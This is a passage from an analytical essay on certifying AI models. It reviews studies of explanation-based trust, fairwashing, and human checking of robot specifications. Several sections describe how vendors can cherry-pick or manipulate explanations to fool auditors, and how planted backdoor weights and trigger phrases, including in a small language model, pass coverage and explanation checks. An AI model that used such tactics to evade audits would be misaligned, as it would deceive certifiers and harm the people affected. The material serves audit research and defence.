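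More information does not always increase trust. Wall and colleagues cite one study in which too much information reduced trust, and another in which people put the most trust in the simplest charts of COVID-19 forecasts, which also led to the worst predictions of deaths. A vendor therefore can't count on winning approval by adding more panels. But developers who add panels in good faith may win approval unintentionally, especially in a field whose traditional mission was to enhance trust. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) acknowledges that mission and calls for displays that support doubt as well.

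Even a complete and accurate explanation can fail to reveal discrimination if the model uses a proxy for the prohibited feature. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, had 350 people predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with the help of a model biased against women. For some participants the model used gender directly. For others it used the applicant's university, and some of the universities were women's colleges. Of every ten applicants, the model predicted repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's was 0.67. American anti-discrimination law treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a harmful effect on the disadvantaged group.

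Bar charts of each feature's influence helped people recognise the bias when the charts listed "gender", but made no significant difference when they listed "university". Yet in both versions, people who saw the charts accepted fewer women than those who saw only the predictions, so even participants who were more aware of the bias went along with it more often. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts may have helped people rationalise the model's predictions. Alternatively, the charts may have made the model look competent. Accuracy did rise slightly with agreement, because the researchers had built the link between gender and repayment into the data.

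After the first ten applicants, the researchers told all participants that the model had failed the 0.8 test, and told some participants in the university version which colleges were mostly female. In that version, explanations combined with these disclosures improved both awareness of the bias and the fairness of decisions. Without explanations, the full disclosure improved awareness but not decisions. The charts became useful once readers knew that an applicant's university could indicate gender, which feature attributions don't show.

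### When the explainer wants approval

The law students received their explanations from researchers with no stake in the verdict, but a certifier will often receive them from the company that wants to sell the model. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) build their argument in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* on this difference. In a cooperative context, such as a team debugging its own model, the people giving and reading the explanation want the same thing, whereas in an adversarial context their interests conflict. The paper's main example is a bank that must explain a refused loan to a customer who may sue. A vendor facing a certifier is in a similar position.

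Such a provider does not need to forge an explanation, because a complicated model has no single correct one. Bordt and colleagues ran four standard methods on one prediction by one model and got four different accounts of which features mattered. One method gave a large role to the first feature in the data, and another ranked the ninth highest. Each method rests on reasonable assumptions, and a provider can pick the one whose output looks best. The provider can also alter the explanation by changing the method's settings or comparison data, or by making small changes to the model.

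A vendor who deals with the same regulator for years has a reputation to protect. Bordt and colleagues accept that repeated dealings give the vendor some incentive to be truthful, but only if the regulator can test its explanations. They doubt that it can. An examiner without access to the model can check little more than whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and one with enough access to do better might as well test the decisions directly. This last point is slightly overstated, since an explanation can suggest which decisions to test, and output tests have their own limits. Still, a vendor's explanation is better used to decide what to investigate than to settle whether the model discriminates.

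Hinns and colleagues measured how hard the testing is for counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what change would have altered the outcome. In their opening example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have got it with a single change, being a man, and the bank had said it preferred explanations with the fewest changes. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it does not rank first under the provider's real criterion.

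In the next test, an imaginary auditor had the model, the code and the stated criterion for choosing explanations. The provider secretly avoided any explanation that mentioned sex, marital status or family relationship. When the criterion was closeness to the original case, the auditor could see that some of the explanations were not the best available. When it was the number of features changed, many explanations tied, and the first ten cases showed no sign of the avoidance. Eight of the first 100 cases did, but an auditor who drew ten of those 100 at random would miss all eight about 42 per cent of the time. The provider can also look at the candidate explanations before announcing a criterion, and the auditor can then reproduce the selection exactly.

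Making an unfair model look fair through its explanations is called fairwashing. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that fairwashing remains possible even when the model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations and does not inspect the model. Researchers have made some progress on detecting it. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) recreated a known way of fooling LIME and a similar method, and found that a new quality measure called AXE always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. Such a measure could help a certifier spot an explanation that names the wrong feature, but it would help less in the bank's case, because the bank's statement about income and years of work was correct.

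Hinns and colleagues therefore trust standard, reproducible procedures more than attempts to catch manipulation afterwards. In a certification task, this would mean that the certifier chooses the explanation method, the cases and the ranking rule before anyone sees the results. The six law students who questioned the bail model had a simple version of this arrangement, since they decided what to ask.

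## Checking the rules that govern a robot's plans

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 participants the exact rules that a simulated robot had to follow in a game of capture the flag and asked whether a robot that obeyed them would always win. The participants were right 45 per cent of the time. The rules fully determined the answer, so missing or false evidence could not explain the wrong verdicts, whereas the law students who approved the bail model had read a summary that left out what mattered.

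These rules, called formal specifications, are statements in mathematical logic that every permitted plan must satisfy. Engineers originally wrote them so that software could prove facts about a system. More recently, some roboticists have built programs that learn specifications from examples of behaviour, and they often call the results interpretable to humans. Ho Chit Siu told MIT News (2023) that such researchers confuse having a precise meaning with being understandable to people.

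### Always, eventually and a guard

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for statements about quantities that change over time, such as a robot's position. Two of its operators are enough for an example. G[a,b](p), read "always", means that p holds at every moment from time a to time b. F[a,b](p), read "eventually", means that p holds at one or more moments in that interval. A small specification might be

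F[0,6](x = 5 ∧ y = 1) ∧ F[7,12](x = 1),

where ∧ means "and". In words, the robot must be in column 5, row 1 at some point in the first six steps, and in column 1 at some point between steps 7 and 12.

Suppose the flag is in column 5, row 1, and column 1 is the robot's home. The robot starts in column 1, row 1 and can move one square per step. A stationary guard stands in column 3, row 2, and the robot loses if it enters that square. It wins if it fetches the flag and is home by step 12. One permitted plan is to walk along row 1 to the flag and back, which wins. Another is to move up into row 2, walk along it, and move down to the flag at step 6. This plan also satisfies the formula, but it runs into the guard at step 3.

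Participants in the experiment had three possible answers, and small changes to the formula make each of them correct:

- **Invalid, because the robot can lose.** This is the answer for the formula as it stands.
- **Valid.** Adding G[0,12](y = 1), "always stay in row 1", excludes the route past the guard, so every permitted plan wins.
- **Invalid, because no plan is possible.** Adding G[0,12](x ≤ 4) instead keeps the robot out of column 5, where the flag is.

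The last answer needs its own category because if no plan satisfies the rules, it is trivially true that every plan satisfying them wins, even though the robot can't move and is therefore useless.

The real specifications contained between 17 and 49 symbols, which Siu described to MIT News as no more than a paragraph of text. Participants completed a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, then each judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. They saw a map of the game and a specification presented as a raw formula, as text or as a decision tree, a format that machine-learning researchers often call intrinsically interpretable. The text version replaced the formula's symbols with English words, gave each statement its own line and indented the nested parts.

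### A score below "always valid"

The average score was 13.6 out of 30 (45 per cent), with a standard deviation of 6.1 (20 percentage points). Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time without reading anything would have scored about 50 per cent. The standard error of the average is about 0.8 of a question, so the shortfall could be due to chance, but there is no sign that people scored better by reading the rules than they would have by ignoring them.

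The participants beat the 33 per cent expected from blind guessing among three answers, but doing so takes no understanding. Someone who ignored the specifications, answered "valid" 70 per cent of the time and split the rest evenly between the other two answers would get 70 per cent of the valid cases and 15 per cent of the invalid ones right, or 42.5 per cent overall.

The participants leaned towards approval. Siu and colleagues report this bias as Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations (and is not the d′ of signal detection theory). Right answers outnumbered wrong ones on valid specifications (d = 0.82), but wrong answers outnumbered right ones on specifications that allowed the robot to lose (d = −1.12). A certifier with this pattern would approve sound rules fairly reliably but miss most of the dangerous ones.

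The scoring makes the misses look slightly worse than they were. Participants got no credit for saying that no plan was possible when a plan could lose. A certifier who made the same mistake would have rejected the specification for the wrong reason, but would still have kept the robot out of service. The published averages don't separate these errors from mistaken approvals, so they can't be used to calculate a miss rate.

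The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the text version and several commented that it helped to see what the symbols meant. Unfamiliar notation therefore can't be the whole problem. Longer and more deeply nested specifications were not significantly harder either, although the data showed a slight trend in that direction. Participants saw only the rules and the map, not the robot's plans, whereas people who judged the dog classifiers could also use wrong breed names as evidence.

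### Finding a plan that works

Siu and colleagues suggest that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Psychologists call this satisficing, Herbert Simon's word for settling on the first option that seems good enough. The trouble is that finding a winning plan answers a different question. Let φ be the specification. The claim that a certifier has to check is

for every plan p: if p satisfies φ, then p wins.

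A person who has found a winning plan has shown only that

there is a plan p that satisfies φ and wins.

In the guard example, the walk along row 1 proves the second statement and rules out the answer "no plan is possible". But the walk exists whether or not the rules also permit the route through row 2, so it doesn't show whether the specification is valid or allows a loss.

Finding one permitted plan that loses is enough to show that the specification is invalid, but finding winning plans proves it valid only if the certifier has covered all the possibilities. If nine out of ten permitted plans win, a certifier who checks three at random has a 73 per cent chance of picking three that win. People probably do worse, because they don't choose plans at random. Someone thinking about how to get the flag will imagine a robot that avoids the guard, even if no rule tells it to.

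This explanation fits the errors, but the experiment didn't record how participants searched. Siu and colleagues mention two other tendencies that would favour approval: a reluctance to spend effort on negative statements and a preference for leaving things as they are. The pay may also have contributed, because participants got about 67 cents for each correct answer and so lost no more by approving a dangerous rule than by rejecting a safe one.

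Earlier data contain hints of the same bias. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied how students and researchers understand linear temporal logic, an older relative of STL. In one task, participants saw a formula and a single sequence of states, such as which lights on a panel were on at each step, and said whether the sequence satisfied the formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found that people did much better than in the robot experiment. Correct answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones for both matches and mismatches in all three rounds, except for one set of mismatches.

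The comparison is loose because Greenman's participants all had some training in the logic, chose between two answers instead of three, and judged one sequence rather than every sequence the formula allows. One of the rounds had only 11 participants. Still, the gap in scores is what one would expect if people can apply a rule to a case they are shown but struggle to think of other cases.

One translation question in the same study illustrates the second difficulty. The formula required that whenever the red light is on, it must be off at the next step and on again at the step after. Eight responses described a light that blinks forever. But a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula, because the rule applies only once the light is on. Greenman and colleagues suspect a kind of confirmation bias and think people might have avoided the mistake if the question had also asked for a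 sequence that breaks the rule. They also found that people who translated formulas into English were more likely to add an "always" or "eventually" that wasn't there than to overlook one that was. Adding an "always" is the more dangerous error for a certifier, who would then believe the rules guarantee something they don't.

### Experts and their confidence

Siu and colleagues recruited some participants from research groups that work on formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such specifications. They counted 13 of the 62 participants as familiar with the field, after lowering the self-ratings of people whose comments showed they had misunderstood the term, some by mistaking everyday arithmetic for formal logic. Familiarity correlated weakly with higher scores (0.28), and scores varied considerably within the familiar group.

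The familiar participants were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong verdicts. Their confidence was therefore of little use in deciding whether to accept a verdict.

Novices were significantly more confident in their correct answers than in their incorrect ones, but the difference was only 0.12 standard deviations, far too small to be useful. The familiar group had 13 people, so the study could easily have missed a difference of that size among them. The results therefore don't show that novices were much better at judging their own answers. The groups differed more clearly in their level of confidence, which rose with expertise much more than accuracy did.

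Siu and colleagues reasonably defend the experts by noting that people in formal methods usually write specifications or use software to prove things about them, and seldom check by hand what a set of rules permits. Practice in breaking rules may be more useful for this task than practice in writing them, so they suggest looking at how auditors, quality-assurance staff and some lawyers are trained.

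### Asking people to show their work

The following year, the same group tested active learning as a possible remedy in a follow-up also titled *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024). In active learning, students do something with the material instead of only reading it. The researchers recruited 55 people, mostly from the general public, and gave each of them ten specifications. The robot now had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of an opponent. Participants answered "valid" or "invalid", so guessing would give an average accuracy of 50 per cent.

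Two of the groups had to draw plans on the map before they could answer. They had to submit three winning plans that followed the rules to call a specification valid, or one losing plan that followed the rules to call it invalid. For one of these groups, software rejected any plan that broke the rules. A control group answered without drawing plans. The figures exclude eight people who gave up on the task.

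| Group | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | 62% | 20 minutes |
| **Drew plans, no feedback** | 66% | 36 minutes |
| **Drew plans, with feedback** | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than chance, and the differences between them were not significant. Drawing plans roughly doubled the time people spent. The groups were small (13 to 15 people each after exclusions), and the published averages and standard deviations suggest that the true effect of drawing plans with feedback could be anywhere from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 16. The study therefore rules out a dramatic improvement in a single session, but a smaller, worthwhile improvement is still possible.

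The bias towards approval did not reappear as a significant effect. Whether a specification was valid made no reliable difference to how often people judged it correctly. This weakens the case for treating the bias as general, although the task had also changed. People chose between two answers instead of three, the specifications were longer, and all of them used the words "always" and "eventually" instead of symbols.

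The plans people drew are more informative than their scores. In the group without feedback, 34 per cent of the plans broke the rules they were supposed to obey. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn plans that obeyed the rules than people who correctly refused it. As the satisficing explanation predicts, those who wrongly approved had found permitted plans that won and concluded that the specification was safe. Some of those who correctly refused had based their verdict on a losing plan that the specification did not allow, so they would score as good certifiers even though they reached the right answer through a misreading.

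The design may also have given people practice at looking for successes when they should have been looking for failures, because anyone who suspected that a specification was valid had to produce three successes. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that drawing plans may have narrowed people's attention to a few possibilities. One participant described a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get tagged, and, if that proved impossible, to check whether it could still fail to reach the goal in time. This is a search for failure, and it covers both ways of losing. Nobody has yet compared it with the usual approach by teaching it to one group and not another.

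### How far the result applies

The participants in these experiments were mostly new to the task, with a short introduction and a few dollars at stake. A real certifier would know the robot, would probably have some idea of how often its specifications are faulty, and might lose a job over a missed fault. Siu and colleagues therefore don't treat 45 per cent as an estimate of how professionals perform. The even split between valid and invalid cases was also artificial, as in the study of chest X-rays.

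A more basic objection is that people weren't needed, because a computer could have answered every question in the game. Hurley and colleagues reply that the experiment needed a goal with a known answer, and that winning the game stands in for goals that are hard to write down, such as watching out for nearby cyclists. A program can prove that a robot obeys its rules, but someone still has to judge whether the rules match what people want. *No Free Checker*, a survey by Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) of about 150 methods for checking robot behaviour, likewise cautions that formal checks can give strong guarantees only if the written criteria and the assumptions about the robot and its surroundings represent the real task.

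Researchers had rarely tested whether people can make this judgment. For their 2023 paper, Siu and colleagues searched for publications from 2012 to 2022 that combined temporal logic with claims of interpretability, explainability or transparency, and found 25 relevant ones. Three cited social science research to support the claim. None built the cited findings into its method, and none had anyone other than its authors interpret a specification.

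The larger field has a similar problem, although its size is disputable. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a database for papers on explainable AI and could confirm human testing in 128 of the 18,254 they found, or 0.7 per cent. This figure is almost certainly too low, because their filter looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in titles and abstracts, and would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". They also cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had tested an explanation on users. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7 per cent. Many of the tests they found were weak, because they had only two or three experts as participants or simply asked whether the system seemed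 explainable.

### Helping people look for failures

Siu and colleagues propose three changes to what the certifier sees. The first is to show several specifications and ask which one is valid, which would remove the bias towards approval because the certifier can't simply say yes. As with any forced choice, someone has to make sure that at least one of the options is valid. The second is to show examples of the robot's behaviour next to the rules, and the third is to reorganise the rules into equivalent forms that people find easier to use.

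Examples could help or harm depending on how someone picks them. Showing three winning runs would reinforce the habit that causes the problem. Showing a permitted plan that loses would immediately reveal that the rules allow a loss, but finding one automatically requires a written definition of losing. Even well-chosen failures don't always help. *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research* reports online experiments in which the smallest possible counterexample to a specification helped people reason about it in some cases and hindered them in others.

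Hurley and colleagues suggest having software show the certifier a varied set of plans that barely satisfy the rules, which are the most likely to obey the rules and still violate what people meant by them. Software can find these plans because STL can measure the margin by which a plan satisfies a rule. If the rule is to stay at least two metres from a person, a plan that comes no closer than 2.1 metres has a margin of 0.1 metres. However, this method can't detect a missing rule, because margins can only be measured for rules in the specification. In the game with the guard, for example, the robot could lose because the specification had no rule about the guard.

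Training is the other option, and some later work could be used for it. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that drills students on the logic's operators and adapts to their mistakes. It addresses misreadings of the formula, which were only part of what went wrong in the robot experiments. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) comes closer to teaching people to look for failures. Participants saw a simulated robot make a wrong move, corrected it and explained their reasoning, and they remembered the robot's rules better over time. But they were tested on predicting the robot's route, not on deciding whether its rules were good enough.

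## An argument that testing outputs is not enough

The experiments so far give a certifier some reason to distrust explanations. She could instead run the model on thousands of test cases and count its mistakes. In August 2026, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis published a proof that such testing can miss serious failures. Their paper, *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, describes two models with identical test results, one of which fails badly in use. It concludes that a certifier also needs evidence about how a model reaches its decisions.

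The proof is valid, and the fault it describes can occur in practice. But the proof assumes that the certifier sees only the model's outputs on ordinary test cases, and many certifiers can do more.

### Two models with the same test results

Suppose a city uses a model to decide which bridges to close. The model combines two sensor readings, a and b, into a score and closes the bridge if the score is above zero. A third input, v, is 1 when a backup sensor has replaced the main one and 0 otherwise. The sound model f ignores v, but the compromised model f′ gives it a large negative weight:

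score of f = 2a − b

score of f′ = 2a − b − 8v

All the main sensors work during testing, so v is always 0 and the last term vanishes. Later, a storm disables some of them.

| Bridge | a | b | v | Score of f | Score of f′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Damaged, in testing** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 (close) | 5 (close) |
| **Undamaged, in testing** | 1 | 4 | 0 | −2 (keep open) | −2 (keep open) |
| **Damaged, after the storm** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 (close) | −3 (keep open) |

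The models give the same score on every test case, so any figure calculated from those scores is also the same. That includes accuracy and coverage (how often a model's set of possible answers contains the true one). Shakhovska and colleagues call these figures prediction-side certificates. Each depends only on the joint distribution of (X, Y, f(X)) over the cases from which the tests are drawn, where X is the input, Y the true answer and f(X) the model's output. More test cases of the same kind would therefore not distinguish the models.

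The loss after the storm can be large. Suppose that half the bridges need closing, that f judges 90 per cent of them all correctly, and that the −8 outweighs any positive score. If backup sensors take over on 40 per cent of bridges, regardless of their condition, f′ keeps all of those open and is correct for half of them. Its accuracy drops to 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 per cent.

The models differ in their sensitivity profiles, which list how strongly the score responds to each input. Ignoring signs, the profile is (2, 1, 0) for f and (2, 1, 8) for f′. The paper compares profiles by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions. Here it is 5/√(5 × 69), or about 0.27. By the theorem, suitable models exist for any gap in this measure short of the maximum and any loss of accuracy below 50 percentage points. In a computer check with a planted weight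 of 8, the two models had identical test results, but their accuracy in use was 82 per cent and 41 per cent.

A certifier who has only the test results has the same evidence about f and f′, so she will refuse to certify each equally often, whatever rule she follows. Her d′ for this pair is zero, as it was for the law students who had only a summary of the bail model.

Shakhovska and colleagues present the construction only as proof that such models exist, and the theorem doesn't show how common they are. Ordinary training would seldom produce f′, because when an input is always zero, training doesn't increase its weight, and the usual penalty on large weights pushes that weight towards zero. But someone could plant the weight deliberately, or the training data could include conditions that the test data lack. There is also evidence that a looser version of the problem occurs without an attacker.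 *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that models with equally good scores on held-out data often behave very differently in real-world settings, depending on arbitrary choices made during training.

### When the feature is almost always zero

A second theorem covers inputs that vary slightly during testing. If the variance of v is at most ε², the gap between the two models' test results shrinks towards zero as ε does, but the gap between their sensitivity profiles does not. In the paper's simulation, the gap in coverage stayed below 0.005 for ε up to 0.1, and the gap between profiles stayed near 0.4.

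This version is closer to ordinary failures. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests include very little snow and whose owner lives where it snows constantly. The average test result is almost useless for predicting how the car will perform for that owner.

But the second theorem is also weaker than the paper's wording suggests. For an input that is either 0 or 1, an ε of 0.1 means that v is 1 in about one case in a hundred, so roughly 100 of 10,000 test bridges would have a backup sensor. The compromised model's accuracy on those 100 would be very low, even though its average over all 10,000 would hardly change. Accuracy on a subgroup is also calculated from test predictions, so the claim that all such figures converge can't be right, though it holds for averages over the whole test set. If the model is linear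 and its scores are visible, an auditor could recover the weight on v by ordinary regression, provided that the test cases are varied enough.

She would still need enough test cases, and a reason to separate them by type of sensor. Srivastava calculates that if a condition occurs in 0.1 per cent of cases, a tester needs 2,996 random cases for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A single wrong answer would not stand out much among the model's ordinary mistakes.

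### What an auditor can learn without seeing inside

Shakhovska and colleagues argue that nobody can certify a black-box system, whose weights and internal calculations the auditor can't see, against this kind of fault before deployment. They conclude that the vendor must arrange some form of internal access, for example through an audit on its own premises or by depositing the weights with a third party.

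This doesn't follow from the theorem. The proof assumes that the auditor's inputs come from the same distribution as the test cases, but an auditor with black-box access can often enter any input she likes. She can expose the fault with one more query by taking the damaged bridge in the first row of the table, changing v from 0 to 1, and running the model again. The sound model still closes the bridge, but the compromised one opens it.

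The same query also gives the sensitivity that the paper treats as structural evidence. The change in the score divided by the change in the input is (−3 − 5)/1 = −8, which is the planted weight. So in this example, the sensitivity profile describes the model's outputs on unusual inputs. The theorem shows that tests are uninformative about conditions they don't cover, which is a good reason to test a wider range of inputs but doesn't establish that the auditor has to inspect the model's internals.

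An auditor can still fail to find an input that reveals a fault. If a fault appears only for one exact setting of 30 yes-or-no inputs, there are about a billion settings to try. Srivastava also analyses a worst case in which a share ε of all inputs is dangerous and scattered at random. An auditor who makes m queries then has at most an mε chance of finding a dangerous input, however she chooses her queries. If one input in a million is dangerous, 10,000 queries give her at most a 1 per cent chance. Srivastava says that typical trained models need not be like this.

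Examining a model's internals may not solve the hard cases either. Srivastava's favourable result for internal access assumes a probe that recognises the hidden trigger better than chance, and finding such a probe may be most of the problem. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) starts from an earlier proof that an attacker can plant faults that no efficient method can detect. It shows that a defender can sometimes remove such a fault without detecting it or seeing the model's parameters.

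*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) explains why internal access is still valuable: it allows stronger attacks on a system, closer study of its workings and further training to see what behaviour emerges. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because the answers come from the system as people would use it. The two kinds of access work well together. An engineer who sees a weight of −8 on the backup sensor knows what to test, and the test shows whether the model leaves a damaged bridge open.

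### A check that nobody reads

The explanation certificate in the paper is a calculation. A program works out the model's sensitivity profile φ, compares it with a reference profile φ₀, and reports

S = 1 − cos(φ, φ₀).

The model passes if S is at most 0.20. The profile comes from the weights for a linear model and from various importance scores for other models. Nobody looks at the profile or judges whether the reasons make sense, so the paper provides no evidence that a person with a heat map would catch the fault.

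Unlike a human reader, a calculation can compare thousands of weights without fatigue. It can also use differences that people don't notice, as Cardozo and colleagues' classifier did with heat maps.

However, computing S requires a reference model that someone has good reason to trust. The proof uses the sound model as the reference, but a certifier who had that model could simply deploy it. In practice, the reference is likely to be an earlier or better-trained version of the same model, so S measures how much the model has changed. If the husky and wolf classifier had relied on snow from the start, later versions that relied on snow in the same way would have an S of zero, although a person who saw the snow highlighted could object.

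A profile can also change without any change in behaviour. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) describes a loan model that gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The paper introduces a third input, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income, and adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score. This term is always zero, so every applicant gets the same decision as before. But the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, so gender looks negligible. The separation theorem uses the same trick, and Anders and colleagues use it to show that explanations are not proof of fairness.

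Neural networks raise a further difficulty, because their profiles often come from methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. These methods take the difference between the model's output on one case and its output on some comparison cases, and divide it among the features, so a feature's score partly reflects behaviour far from that case. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that two networks can have the same score for a feature when only one of them responds to small changes in it. In the worst case, any rule for detecting a spurious feature from such scores is no better than guessing, because its hit rate is no higher than its false-alarm rate. In experiments with trained networks, both methods performed close to random guessing. The result does not apply to linear models. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest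 changing the feature many times and watching the output, which requires no access to the inside of the model.

### The certificate in use

Shakhovska and colleagues tested their approach mainly on 30,066 messages from eleven war-reporting channels on Telegram. A linear model predicted from the text whether a message would be in the top or bottom third for forwarding. They trained the model on messages from January 2026 and tested it on later months, with training sets of different sizes and a coverage target of 90 per cent.

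| Training messages | Test month | Coverage | Accuracy | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4,000** | January | 95.3% | 86.7% | 0.13 |
| **4,000** | May | 81.0% | 66.3% | 0.13 |
| **300** | January | 90.6% | 72.4% | 0.33 |
| **300** | May | 84.3% | 61.0% | 0.33 |

A model's competence envelope is the set of conditions under which it passes both checks. Here the model passed if coverage was at least 88 per cent and S was at most 0.20. Four of the 25 combinations of test month and training size qualified, all with at least 2,400 training messages and a test month of January or February.

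Coverage fell as the news changed, and S rose when training data were scarce. The paper treats this as evidence that each check detects failures the other misses, and reports similar patterns with Reddit posts and other types of model. In the Telegram experiment, though, the design produces much of the pattern. S depends on the trained weights, which don't change when new messages arrive, so its value is the same every month. Coverage holds up with little training data because the method gives wider sets of answers when the model is less certain. Accuracy in January fell from 87 to 72 per cent as the training set shrank, so a certifier who looked at accuracy would have seen the problem without S.

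How much S helped predict the model's real error also varied. On Telegram, adding S to coverage raised the share of variation in error explained from 75 to 76 per cent. On Reddit, it raised the share from 57 to 67 per cent.

The researchers tested the theorem more directly by attacking the training data. They planted a rare phrase in some of the widely forwarded messages, so that the model learned to associate it with popularity. They then added the phrase to unpopular messages and counted how often the model labelled them popular.

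| Popular training messages with the phrase | Accuracy | Coverage | S | Unpopular messages labelled popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 73.3% | 89.9% | 0.098 | 27.9% |
| **35%** | 78.5% | 89.6% | 0.120 | 76.8% |
| **80%** | 89.3% | 89.9% | 0.177 | 88.4% |

Coverage did not reveal the attack, and accuracy improved as the attacker took control. This is the paper's best practical argument for looking beyond test scores. The validation messages in these runs also contained the phrase, so it was not strictly dormant. But a second run, with certification done entirely on clean messages, had much the same result, with coverage staying near 90 per cent and the attack succeeding 89 per cent of the time.

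S did rise with the strength of the attack, and the paper reports a correlation of 0.79 between the two. Yet even at its highest, 0.177, it was below the limit of 0.20, so the certificate would have approved the captured model. A clean model trained on 2,400 messages had an S of 0.18. Lowering the limit to catch the attack would therefore have meant refusing that model as well. The certificate did refuse a model from which the researchers had deleted the smallest 70 per cent of weights, with an S of 0.26, although its coverage was still 88 per cent. (Accuracy, which the paper calls misleading, also has a correlation of about 0.80 with the attack's success. A certifier might well ask why a model had suddenly improved by 16 points.)

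The individual weights were more revealing than S. Under the strongest attack, pieces of the planted phrase made up half of the 20 features whose influence had grown most. A person reading that list might well wonder why such an odd phrase mattered so much. The researchers did not show the list to anyone, so it is unknown how many people would have noticed.

The check was less useful on a language model. The researchers adapted Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to the same task and planted a trigger phrase in its training data. When 20 per cent of one class contained the trigger, the attack worked 99 per cent of the time, and coverage on clean messages stayed between 88 and 90 per cent. The explanation check missed the trigger too, because it applied Integrated Gradients to clean messages, and a phrase that is absent from a message gets no score. In a linear model, an auditor can read the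 weight on a word even if no message contains it. The formal version of the theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the reference cases exercise every input, including the dormant one. For the language model, that would have required messages containing the trigger, and an auditor who had those could have checked the outputs instead.

### The comparison with inspecting a structure

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, argue more broadly for examining how models decide. They compare explanation to structural inspection in engineering, because explanations concern why a model behaves as it does as well as how it has performed so far. They propose three kinds of evidence: whether explanations agree with physical laws and other established knowledge, how explanations change under unusual conditions, and whether inconsistent explanations indicate that the model is uncertain.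 They want regulators to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding", while still using performance tests.

The comparison fits rare failures. A bridge that has carried traffic safely for years may have a crack that will matter under a heavier load, and an inspector can find the crack before that load arrives. A weight on a backup sensor is a similar hidden weakness. The comparison is also reasonable where experts know what a good mechanism looks like. If a model's estimate of bridge damage depends mainly on the colour of the paint, an engineer can reject it without waiting for a collapse. The right reasons for predicting that a Telegram message will be popular are much harder to specify.

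The comparison with structural inspection works less well for the evidence itself. An inspector looks at the steel, while a certifier usually looks at a calculated summary, and the loan example shows how far such a summary can mislead. Vinuesa and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can create a false sense of understanding and need validation of their own. Engineers also have theories that relate the length of a crack to the load the steel can bear. No comparable theory relates an S of 0.20 to a particular risk of failure, and in the Telegram experiment an attacker already controlled a model whose S was below that limit.

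Engineers can also measure how good their inspectors are. *Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Fatigue Cracking* reports 30 hands-on inspections of steel bridge specimens with known cracks. The researchers estimated how long a crack must be for inspectors to find it 50 or 90 per cent of the time. Detection rates were also related to the inspectors' training and experience, and to the temperature on the day. The closest equivalents for explanations are the experiments with planted defects, but those mostly compare a sound model with one that depends heavily on a spurious signal. Estimating how detection rates change with the strength of that dependence would require models that depend on the signal to many different degrees, such as X-ray models whose answers flip in 10, 30 or 60 per cent of cases when someone adds a hospital tag.

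## What professional certifiers expect from explanations

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online workers. In *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) instead interviewed 15 experts who know how technical products get approved. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) Most of the experts valued explanations as a way to find faults during development, but only one seemed to expect them to have more than a medium effect on certification.

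To have an ordinary machine certified, the manufacturer lists the situations in which the machine could injure someone and estimates how dangerous each one is. For the most dangerous, it must follow prescribed methods for avoiding design errors and show that random faults are rarer than a set limit. An independent body then checks the evidence against the relevant standard. Much of the interview study concerns whether an explanation could serve as such evidence.

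### Who the experts were

The researchers approached people in their own networks who had worked or published on certification or explainable AI and knew something about both. All came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. The researchers held 17 interviews between January and March 2024 and dropped two because the person knew too little about one of the fields. To protect the remaining participants, the paper gives few details about their jobs, so we can't tell how many had ever approved or refused a product.

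The paper rates each person's expertise and summarises how much impact each person expected explanations to have on certification. The table below sorts the expected impact by expertise.

| Expected impact | Does research on explanations | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 0 | 3 |
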